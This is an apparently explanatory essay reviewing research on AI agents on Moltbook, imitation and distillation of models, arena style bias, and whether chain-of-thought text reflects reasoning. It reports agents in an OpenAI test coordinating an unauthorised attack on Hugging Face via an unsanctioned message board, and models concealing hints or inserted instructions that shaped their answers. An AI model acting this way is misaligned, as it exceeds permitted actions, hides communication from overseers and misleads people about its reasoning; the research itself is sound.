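The result about votes may reflect how few votes there were more than how the agents behaved. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that more than half of all posts received no upvotes, so an agent's best and worst scores often differed little. The result about comments is more informative, but it concerns lasting change. An agent might read a post and answer it sensibly, which would count as positive listening, without carrying anything over into its own later posts. Whether anything carries over depends largely on what the agent could remember, and the two teams disagree about that. Li and colleagues say Moltbook's agents had their own memory,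 while Zerhoudi and colleagues say they kept none between sessions.

An average of zero can also hide exceptions. One agent reminded its owner of Islamic prayer times and wrote about ideas from Islamic thought. Another, called Eudaemon_0, took up one of these ideas, the distinction between sincerity and showing off, and repeated it all over the site. Alexander suspected that a messaging app made by Eudaemon_0's owner kept the idea permanently in the agent's instructions. If so, one agent had influenced another, but through a tool outside the forum.

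Zerhoudi and colleagues covered a longer period, with 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. They found little that resembled conversation:

- In 85.6% of the threads with comments, nobody replied to a comment.
- In 91.4% of those threads, the author of the post never came back to comment.
- Only 3.3% of the links between agents went both ways, against 22% to 60% on the human platforms they cite.

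They conclude that Moltbook has the form of social media but not its function. Some of their evidence is less convincing, such as their use of a vocabulary overlap of only about 3% between comments and posts to argue that the comments ignored the posts. Their measure divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in both texts, so a short comment on a long post will always score low. A comment of 20 different words, all taken from a post with 200, would score only 10%. Their own classifier labeled about a third of comments as supporting the post they answered.

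The agents responded more clearly to Moltbook's instructions than to each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the instruction files with activity on the site. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. Other instructions had little effect. Around 1 March, Moltbook told agents to make replying to activity on their own posts their top priority, but in the few days of data that followed, agents were no more likely to return to their threads.

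Other researchers take a more favourable view. Lin and colleagues found that agents formed communities around themes without human direction. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who cite that work, found that more than 90% of the larger communities covered nearly every topic, and that the chess community discussed other topics but not chess. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) compares the agents to programmers who visit a help forum alongside their jobs. Unlike those programmers, however, most agents came because the heartbeat prompted them to, not by choice. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether the site was a thin imitation of human behaviour or whether agents might be social in ways that look very different from human conversation. The second possibility is a fair objection to using Reddit as the standard, but its defenders would still have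 to show that the agents' messages had some effect.

### When pretending is doing

Alexander proposed judging the posts by their causes and effects. If an agent complains about its work on a cryptocurrency site, is it really working on one, and does it complain more when the work goes badly? If a religion forbids its followers to use software tools on the Sabbath, do they stop?

He imagined a man who plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair so faithfully that he gathers a horde, robs the bank and overthrows the mayor. By then, it hardly matters whether he is still playing a role. Likewise, a model that "pretends" to write a program has written one if the program works.

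This argument works for claims about what a model can do. A working program is evidence that the model can program, even if it was only pretending to be a programmer. But the argument assumes that the performance succeeds and gives no reason to expect that it will, so someone still has to check the result, for example by running the program.

This argument does not work for claims about the past. One agent thanked another for a better way of working and said it "used to spend weeks" debating software design. Alexander pointed out that this kind of agent had existed for only a few weeks, and describing a past convincingly does not make it real. We also can't use the argument to determine who had the idea for a post, since an agent can found a religion just as effectively on its owner's orders.

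Claims about feelings can be partly tested. Alexander suggested that if obstacles in a project put an agent into some state that makes it avoid similar projects later, we could reasonably call it annoyed. We could test for such a state by offering the agent a choice of projects. Neither this test nor a convincing statement from the agent that it is conscious would show whether the annoyance feels like anything. Alexander left that question to philosophers.

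By his own standard, Alexander judged Moltbook "not too real yet". Agents announced projects and then abandoned them. Three agents planned a one-day strike for 1 March, when they would switch to freely available models. Posting on Moltbook fell by about half in early March. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to the new instructions, which told agents not to post merely because some time had passed, but a reader who knew of the plan could have taken the drop for a strike.

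A few posts did have consequences. At least one agent seems to have earned a small payment for writing a review. Zerhoudi and colleagues found posts that exposed passwords and access keys, which can do harm even if the agent that posted them understood nothing about them.

### Messages that went with action

Alexander expected the gap between talk and action to close as agents became able to carry out longer tasks. Six months later, agents in a test at OpenAI took part in a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated the hack over several days, exchanging messages on a shared board that nobody had authorised. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days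 at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done.

A call for joint action on Moltbook could be worded identically to a message on the OpenAI agents' board. But the OpenAI messages accompanied joint action against a real company, Hugging Face, while the planned strike on Moltbook had attracted only three agents when Alexander wrote about it. Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion whether or not the agents understood what they wrote to each other. The intrusion alone does not show that the agents were conscious or resented anyone, or how much any particular message contributed. To measure a message's contribution, researchers would have to alter messages in a safe copy of the test.

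## Models trained to sound like ChatGPT

Researchers could only guess how posts on Moltbook came about. In 2023, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied imitation using models they had trained themselves, so they knew what text each one had learned from.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, other developers soon found a cheap way to make something similar. They took a freely available language model, collected ChatGPT's answers to thousands of questions, and trained the free model to answer in the same way. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the industry expected companies with closed models to lose their advantage soon.

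### Good ratings and flat scores

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitation models. They started with GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion. They trained these base models on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

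About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. When the researchers used GPT-4 as the judge, its ratings showed the same trends but favored ChatGPT slightly more. They write that the quality of the imitations' answers surprised them at first.

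They then gave the models tests with known answers, including Natural Questions, which asks for facts that Wikipedia covers. ChatGPT scored 31 on that test.

| Training on ChatGPT's answers | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

Training on the broad mix, which had produced the answers that crowd workers liked, lowered both models' scores. It also did not improve scores on a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge or on a programming test, and adding more of the same data did not help. Larger base models did better on all three tests. The crowd workers could not notice the weakness in programming because the researchers had left out coding prompts as too hard for the workers to judge.

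The fall on Natural Questions may overstate the loss of ability. The test counts an answer only if it matches the reference exactly, so a model trained to reply in full paragraphs could lose marks even when its reply contains the right answer. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict of this kind between the conversational training and the tests. Such a conflict is a weaker explanation for the lack of any gain on the multiple-choice test.

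### What a little training changes

The researchers also measured how closely the imitations matched ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA model did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitation 81%, and ChatGPT, answering a second time, 83%. GPT-4 judged 57% of the base model's answers to have an authoritative tone. After training on 20 million tokens of imitation data, the smallest amount in this comparison, the share was 99%.

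One prompt was a question about how "actor-critic" methods in machine learning improve on an older method called REINFORCE. The answers from ChatGPT and the best imitation both began with an overview, listed the differences and ended with a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly right, but the imitation's included the false claim that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when in its standard form it has no critic.

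A base model gets most of its knowledge from its first and longest stage of training, on text that Gudibande and colleagues estimate is about a thousand times the size of an imitation dataset. Later training mostly teaches it to draw on what it already knows. The model picks up tone and layout easily because nearly every example shows them, but a particular fact may appear in one example or none, and learning who sang one song doesn't help it learn who sang another. Training a model to give answers it lacks the knowledge to support may even teach it to guess.

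This would also explain why the 6,000 factual questions helped. They could have covered only a small part of the material on the test, so the models probably improved mainly by learning to answer such questions briefly from what they already knew.

The models trained to imitate ChatGPT broadly did improve in some real ways. They followed instructions far better than the base models, which often strayed from the task, and they produced less toxic text because they had learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT did. But it was a mistake to conclude from their manner that they also knew what ChatGPT knew.

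### Learning from worked solutions

In 2025 several groups showed that a model can gain ability by copying a stronger one, at least in mathematics, although readers could take the phrase "false promise" to mean that it cannot.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained it largely by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers on problems whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek then used R1's output to train smaller models on about 800,000 examples, a method called distillation.

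The usual test of such models is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), for strong high-school students. It has 30 problems a year, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so writing style doesn't affect the score. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on the 2024 problems, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size and family, scored 26.7%.

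In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) got a large gain from far less data. They collected 59,000 questions, had one of Google's Gemini models write out reasoning and an answer for each, and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 processors. It raised the model's AIME score from 8 problems out of 30 to 15, and its score on a set of doctoral-level science questions from 49.0% to 56.6%. The AIME score reached 17 when the researchers also made the model keep working by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would otherwise have stopped.

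Only 53.6% of the 1,000 worked solutions were correct, according to the model that graded them. The researchers kept the wrong ones because they cared more about the process of reasoning than about the answers. The model trained on the solutions still improved, so it was probably not just learning correct answers.

Developers choose which of their own results to publish, so independent retests matter. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested many such models over repeated runs. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model scored 52.3% on the 2024 AIME, give or take 6 points, while the model it started from, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 20.7%. The distilled model could not have memorised the 2025 AIME, which students sat after DeepSeek had released its models. On that exam, the distilled model scored 39.0% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 8.7%.

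Others have since used the method on a larger scale. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports that Moshkov and colleagues trained a model on 3.2 million worked solutions and won the second Progress Prize of the AI Mathematical Olympiad.

### Why the results differ

The 2023 and 2025 experiments differ in the content and amount of training text, the base models and the tests, so a direct comparison cannot show which difference mattered. But some of the experiments changed only one of these at a time.

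Gudibande and colleagues trained the same base model, LLaMA, on different sets of text. Training on conversations about a wide range of topics did not improve its factual answers, but training on a much smaller set of factual questions did. Similarly, the 2025 models were trained on worked solutions to mathematical problems and then tested on mathematics.

The base model matters too. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports AIME scores for Qwen models of different sizes trained on the same 1,000 solutions: 6.7% at 1.5 billion parameters, 10% at 7 billion, 23.3% at 14 billion and 36.7% at 32 billion. Muennighoff and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, trained on the same data, solved 4 more problems than the largest model here, which shows how much scores on a 30-problem test can vary. Still, the small models clearly gained much less from the solutions than the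 large one did.

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their base model already had the ability to reason, having seen a great deal of reasoning in its initial training, and that training on the 1,000 examples "just activates it". This fits the results across sizes. Gudibande and colleagues gave a similar account of knowledge, in which a small amount of training brings out what the base model already has.

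More data can partly make up for a weaker base model. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 28.7% in the independent retest, while its base scored 11.3%. That base was already a specialized math model, so the comparison with the ordinary Qwen model of the same size is only rough.

Worked solutions may also be easier to learn from than facts, because a method for counting cases applies to many problems while a singer's name answers only one question. A model that has learned to write out intermediate steps can also use them to reach an answer it would have missed if it had answered immediately. Those steps may not show how the model reached its answer.

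Despite their title, Gudibande and colleagues wrote that imitation could close the gap with a far larger dataset or a more capable base model, and developers in 2025 had both. It was surprising that 1,000 examples could improve a good base model so much. The distilled models copied the style of R1's reasoning, but they also solved more problems. A sceptic who remembered the imitations of 2023 could easily have made the mistake of dismissing them as more copies of a style.

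### Style in the chatbot arena

People who choose their own questions might judge better than the 2023 crowd workers, who were paid and had limited time. The best-known source of such judgments is Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The operators rank the models by these votes. In July 2024 the small and cheap GPT-4o-mini ranked far higher than many people expected. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined some of its contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that the OpenAI model wrote in lists with many line breaks and that Claude refused too many requests.

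LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that ran the arena, tried to separate style from content. The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength, chosen so that the differences in strength best predict the votes. LMSYS added terms for style:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + (style coefficients × style differences)

The difference in length, for example, is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). Answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 20/60, or 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens give only 0.02. The other terms covered headings, bold type and lists. LMSYS put all four on a common scale to compare their coefficients.

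Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and no other feature had more than 0.031. A lead of one unit in length therefore multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.249, or about 1.28, which turns an even contest into one of about 56 to 44. This is a modest advantage in a single vote, but many models were close enough for it to change their order:

| Model | Rank before correction | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
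| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The top of the ranking hardly moved, so the votes reflected more than style. The correction may also remove credit a model has earned, because longer answers often contain more, and a full explanation can be better than a bare result. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting. In 2025 its successor extended the correction to emoji and emotional tone, as Chen, Chiang and colleagues describe in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. The extended version has the same limitation.

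In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji deliberately wrote faults into answers and asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare them. The judges preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Using only language models as judges does not solve this problem. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that their preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how good a model is.

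### Two versions of Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *Llama 4*, gave an arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which ranked second. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the downloadable version ranked 32nd once the arena tested it.

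The arena's operators published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version, whose answers were consistently longer, used more formatting and often contained emoticons. The operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and changed their rules. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules had not forbidden customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained its models on test questions.

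Style may not explain the whole gap between second and 32nd place, because the arena's own correction for style moved the experimental version only from second to fifth. Voters may have liked features that the correction did not cover, such as the emoticons, or the tuning may have made some answers more useful. Scores in the middle of the ranking were also so close that a small difference could move a model many places. The published rank belonged to a model that users could not download, so it was poor evidence about the released version.

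### Longer explanations, more confidence

The arena records which answer people prefer, and someone could prefer a long answer without believing it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured belief directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their 301 participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

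In the main experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest kind gave no reason, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The researchers also instructed the models to express low, medium or high confidence. Participants trusted answers with long explanations most and answers with no explanation least.

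The longer explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, participants who read long explanations gave the correct one the higher probability about 54% of the time, compared with 57% for those who read only the statement of confidence. Guessing would give 50%, and the difference between the two groups was too small to be meaningful.

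A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer. These probabilities ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one 75% to 78% of the time, while people given the models' ordinary explanations did so only 59% to 60% of the time. The explanations did not convey all the information in the models' probabilities.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged the models' answers better when the wording matched these probabilities, so that "I am not sure" went with answers the model was likely to get wrong. They simulated this by keeping only the responses where the wording happened to match, rather than testing a new group, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. They also chose questions to cover all levels of the models' confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to easier questions might have had good reason to expect more, so the study probably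 exaggerates how much people overestimate these models in daily use. But this doesn't explain why longer explanations made participants more confident.

### From one right answer to the next

A user who has checked one of a model's answers still has to decide what else the model can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people do this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments, with questions from 79 tasks.

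For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. When they did, success at one subject raised their expectations for related subjects. Mistakes were more likely than correct answers to change their estimates. These changes were regular enough for BERT, the language model from the tests with misleading sentence pairs, to learn to predict when they would happen.

Vafa and colleagues used these predictions to compare eight language models. For users who rely on a model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 against 0.466 for Alpaca, a small imitation model of the kind Gudibande's group studied. For users who need to be 99% sure because mistakes would be serious, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca first with 0.392. The researchers concluded that larger models can induce false confidence,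 since their successes lead people to trust them on questions they get wrong.

The second comparison is much weaker than the first. At the 99% level, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would trust a model on the questions it gets wrong. The figures imply an average estimate of a little over 60% for both models, differing by one or two percentage points. The researchers sampled 500 pairs of questions and used BERT's predictions in place of fresh human judgments, so a difference that small could easily be chance. There is better support for the finding that people gave both models far too much credit on the questions the models got wrong.

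Llama 2 correctly calculated a quantity in economics from figures for income and spending. People who saw this became more confident that it could do a plain sum, but it got the sum wrong. A person who can do the economics has nearly always learned arithmetic first, so the participants were applying a rule that works well for people to a system that had learned in a different order. Llama 2 also followed one set of position changes in a football team but failed at another with almost the same wording.

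## Text that looks like reasoning

Before answering a hard question, a reasoning model such as DeepSeek's R1 writes what looks like rough working, sometimes for dozens of pages. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It can read like a person thinking aloud, with plans, second thoughts and the occasional "aha". When the answer is right, readers naturally assume that the working led to it.

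A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each one based on all the text so far, so anything it has already written can affect what follows. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts how researchers found in 2022 that models did better on simple logic and maths problems when the prompt contained worked examples, or just told the model to think step by step. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first model that learned in training to write out such steps without a special prompt.

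This training rewards correct final answers, as it did for R1. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers typically don't reward or penalize the intermediate text itself. A chain full of mistakes gets the same reward as a flawless one if both end in the right answer, just as Hans got his carrots for the right number however he arrived at it.

The names can mislead too. Quanta Magazine quotes a 1976 complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about researchers who called part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He told them to call it "G0034" instead and see whether they could convince anyone that it understood something. "Chain of thought" and "thinking tokens" are the kind of names he objected to, since using them assumes that the model is thinking, which needs to be tested.

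### Three questions about one calculation

Suppose a model has to multiply 23 by 17 and writes "23 × 10 = 230, 23 × 7 = 161, total 391". A researcher can test whether writing these steps helps by making the model answer many such questions immediately and comparing its scores with and without the steps. The researcher can also change 161 to 171 and see whether the model now answers 401, which tests whether the content of the steps matters.

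Finding out whether the text accurately reports the process is harder. The model may have reached 391 before it wrote anything, or it may have reached 161 by a method the text doesn't mention, as happened when one model wrote a false explanation of how it had added two numbers.

Hardly anyone disputes that models do better when they write out steps before answering. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who is often sceptical of claims about AI reasoning, told Quanta Magazine: "It works. It improves things." But the improvement may come from the extra computation rather than the meaning of the words. The network does a round of computation for every token, so a model that writes 500 tokens before answering has had 500 more rounds. Researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that, under the right conditions, strings of dots could work in place of readable steps.

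### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attack on the idea that these models reason. The team wanted an alternative to maths exams, because models may have seen the problems in training. People had done better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, but models had done worse, which would make sense if they had already seen the 2024 problems. The team instead chose four puzzles that it could make harder by adding pieces, and used a simulator to check every move.

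| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Make n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
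| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order | Depends on the arrangement |

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested five reasoning models, including R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. It also compared R1 and Claude with matching versions that answer without a chain of thought. On the easiest puzzles, the versions without a chain of thought did as well or better. On harder puzzles the chain of thought helped, and on the hardest every model scored about zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. At seven or eight disks, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply.

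Two other results surprised the team. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, even though they had most of their token allowance left. They also did no better when the prompt gave them the algorithm and they only had to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" and that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers.

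A score can collapse without any sudden change in the model. Suppose a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99% of the time, whatever the number of disks. It will solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, in about 73% of attempts (0.99³¹). Its success rate will fall to 28% with seven disks (127 moves), 8% with eight (255 moves), and almost zero with ten (1,023 moves). A person working on paper would show a similar decline.

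But a fixed error rate doesn't fully explain Apple's results. The first mistake typically came around move 40 with eight disks, around move 100 with ten, and before move 50 with twelve, and a constant rate would not produce such swings. The team also made R1 always pick its most probable token, and its accuracy still collapsed. This rules out only unlucky random choices, since a model's most probable token can be wrong.

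### Replies and reruns

A reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Lawsen credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply makes three main objections.

One objection concerns the length of the answers. At about 10 tokens a move, a full solution for 12 disks takes some 41,000 tokens, and one for 13 disks takes some 82,000, which is over Apple's limit of 64,000. But the models were already failing at eight disks, where a solution takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and argues that the models stopped early by choice, citing one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This assumes that the model's text accurately reports why it stopped, which is the assumption in question. Stopping early by choice also cannot explain a wrong move 40 moves into the list.

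The objection about River Crossing is much stronger. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, and Apple had marked the models as failing when they didn't solve it. Apple dropped these cases from its revised paper, but maintains that the models mostly collapsed at three pairs, where the puzzle is solvable.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. Apple's team answered that such programs are well known and probably in the training data. Both points seem fair. Writing the program shows that a model can produce the algorithm, and Apple's test shows that it makes mistakes when carrying it out move by move. Supplying the algorithm didn't help, perhaps because the models could already write it. Apple found the same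 pattern in Checker Jumping, whose solution is probably less familiar.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) at the Spanish National Research Council reran two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and gave the model the current position before each request. The model no longer had to write a long answer, but it still failed at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse and struggled from four disks on. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

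In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This version is easy despite its size, because one pair can row the others across one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings and never separates an actor from his agent. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, a size at which Apple's models had mostly failed.

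The rerun settles part of the dispute. The failures on large River Crossing puzzles came from the test, but output length cannot explain all the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. The Tower of Hanoi failures also depend on how people use the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits the 20-disk puzzle into its 1,048,575 individual moves. For each move, it collects answers from a model until one answer leads the others by a set number of votes. If each answer is right 99% of the time, the errors are independent, and all the wrong answers agree, then a required lead of four votes reduces the chance of a wrong move to 1 in (99⁴ + 1), or about 1 in 96 million. The chance of any mistake in the whole solution is then about 1%.

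The argument continues over newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends Apple's approach to nine puzzles and more recent models, including GPT-5 Pro, and again reports limits. Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results came from a quirk of training and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He works for OpenAI, which makes those models, and the article gives no test results to support his claim.

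Whatever the limits are, they are limits on what a model can do. Someone who loses track of the disks at move 40 of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle may still have been thinking, so a collapse in a model's score can't show that its thinking was an illusion. To find out whether it was, researchers have to test the text itself.

### Working from the wrong maze

Nobody can check every line of R1's rambling English, so Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University chose a problem where a program could check everything. They trained small models from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The working in the training examples came from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore and records the number of steps needed to reach each one. Each line of working adds a cell to the list or marks one as finished, and is either legal or not.

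One model learned from 500,000 mazes, each with its own A* search trace and a correct path. A second learned from the same mazes and paths, but with the traces shuffled so that each maze had another maze's trace. A third learned from only the mazes and paths.

| Working in the training data | New mazes solved | Solved mazes with fully valid working |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – |
| From the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
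| From a different maze | 83.3% | 0% |

The shuffled working could not show the model how to search the maze it was given, but a model that had learned to write such text solved eight times as many mazes as one that wrote none. In a second experiment, with cave-like mazes, a model trained on shuffled working solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for one trained on correct working. The researchers got largely similar results when they retrained an existing language model with 8 billion parameters. Accuracy fell when they shuffled only a small part of the data and rose again as they shuffled more, so they suggest that the working has to be consistent in form but need not be correct. This fits the earlier finding that a model can improve by training on worked solutions even when nearly half of them are wrong.

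Even the model trained on correct working did not always write valid working for the mazes it solved. The paper treats anything short of 100% as evidence that valid working does not reliably predict a right answer. That standard is too strict, because an imperfect sign can still be useful. Its usefulness also depends on how often the model writes valid working when it fails. Other results are stronger evidence. On mazes that required longer searches than those in training, the share of solved mazes with valid working fell to about 52%. Further training that rewarded only correct paths raised the success rate on cave-like mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share with valid working fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

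Readers often take a long chain of thought as a sign that a model is working hard on a difficult problem. On mazes of the type it had trained on, the model did write more when A* needed a longer search. On cave-like mazes, which were new to it, the length of its working had almost nothing to do with the difficulty.

These experiments show that a model can benefit from writing text whose apparent meaning has nothing to do with the problem, but not that models ignore meaningful text they have learned to write. The shuffled model may also have used its tokens in a way that an A* checker cannot detect.

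In their position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati and his group go further and ask researchers to stop describing the text as thought. He told Quanta Magazine that it works more like mumbling to jog one's memory. On his account, the words make the model more likely to retrieve something useful from what it learned in training, and it hardly matters what they are. This could explain why dots are sometimes enough. But almost any success could be described afterward as "approximate retrieval", his term for this process. The idea would be easier to test if it predicted which new problems a model will fail to solve.

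### Cutting and inserting text

Researchers can test whether a chain's content affects the answer by changing the chain. Quanta's article describes a 2025 experiment at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley. It found that 30% to 60% of the steps in some openly available models' chains had little effect on their answers to maths questions. Removing half the steps hardly lowered the scores. Many steps were dispensable, but the answers may have depended heavily on the others.

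*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a passage into a model's thinking. The passage told the model to leave something out of its answer, such as Einstein, and gave a reason. Some reasons were mild, such as that fringe groups had misused his name, and some were extreme, such as a hatred of humans. The insertions affected the models' answers, and the models did not disclose this. The experiment shows that a model can act on what its reasoning contains. But an explicit order is unusually easy to follow, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary steps that the model writes itself.

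*Thought Branches* (2025) describes a finer method called resampling. The researchers stop a chain at some point, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often each final answer appears. If 30% of the continuations end in answer C when the chain stops after its third sentence, and 70% do when it stops after the fourth, then the fourth sentence has made C much more likely. Repeating this at several points shows whether something outside the chain, such as a hint in the question, shifts the answer all at once or gradually.

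### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can also use hints to test whether a chain of thought leaves out something that affected the answer. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a misleading hint, such as a remark that an expert favours C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 openly available reasoning models. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in nearly 88% of cases, and the final answer did in about a third. In 55.4% of cases, only the chain of thought acknowledged it. *Lie to Me* (2026) found an even wider gap in some models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers, although these figures come from keyword counts and are only indicative.

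So anyone looking for a hint's influence should read the chain as well as the answer. But a chain can mention a hint, dismiss it and still end with the answer the hint suggested. Some models would also have switched to C by chance, since they don't always give the same answer to the same question.

The titles of these papers claim more than the counts support, because "know" and "lie" describe what happens inside the model. A model may leave out the hint simply because training favoured answers that explain the subject without discussing the prompt. Whatever the reason, an explanation that omits the hint is incomplete.

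Explanations can also be misleading without a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models sometimes answer yes both to "Is X bigger than Y?" and, in a separate conversation, to "Is Y bigger than X?", each time with an argument that looks coherent on its own. If a model tends to say yes whichever way round the question is, the facts it cites probably didn't determine its answer.

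### Chains that are hard to read

Some of R1's chains of thought drift into text that people can barely follow. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran an earlier experiment on R1 with the same code but a different company hosting the model, and got much more readable chains. Their average illegibility score was 2.30, and none scored above 5. The earlier text may therefore have been hard to read partly because of how the first company ran the model, which is a reason to check the hosting before concluding that R1 reasons in a private language or that the text is noise.

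To find out whether a model uses unreadable passages to reach its answer, a researcher would have to delete them and have the model answer from the remaining text. If accuracy fell, the model had probably been using them, although the unfamiliar input could also have caused the drop. If accuracy stayed the same, the model had not needed them.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as readable. According to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), some ask people whether they can follow a chain of reasoning, while others use a strong language model as the judge. A strong model may fill in missing steps that a weaker reader could not. Neither method tests whether a readable chain is true.

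### Grading the rule as well as the answer

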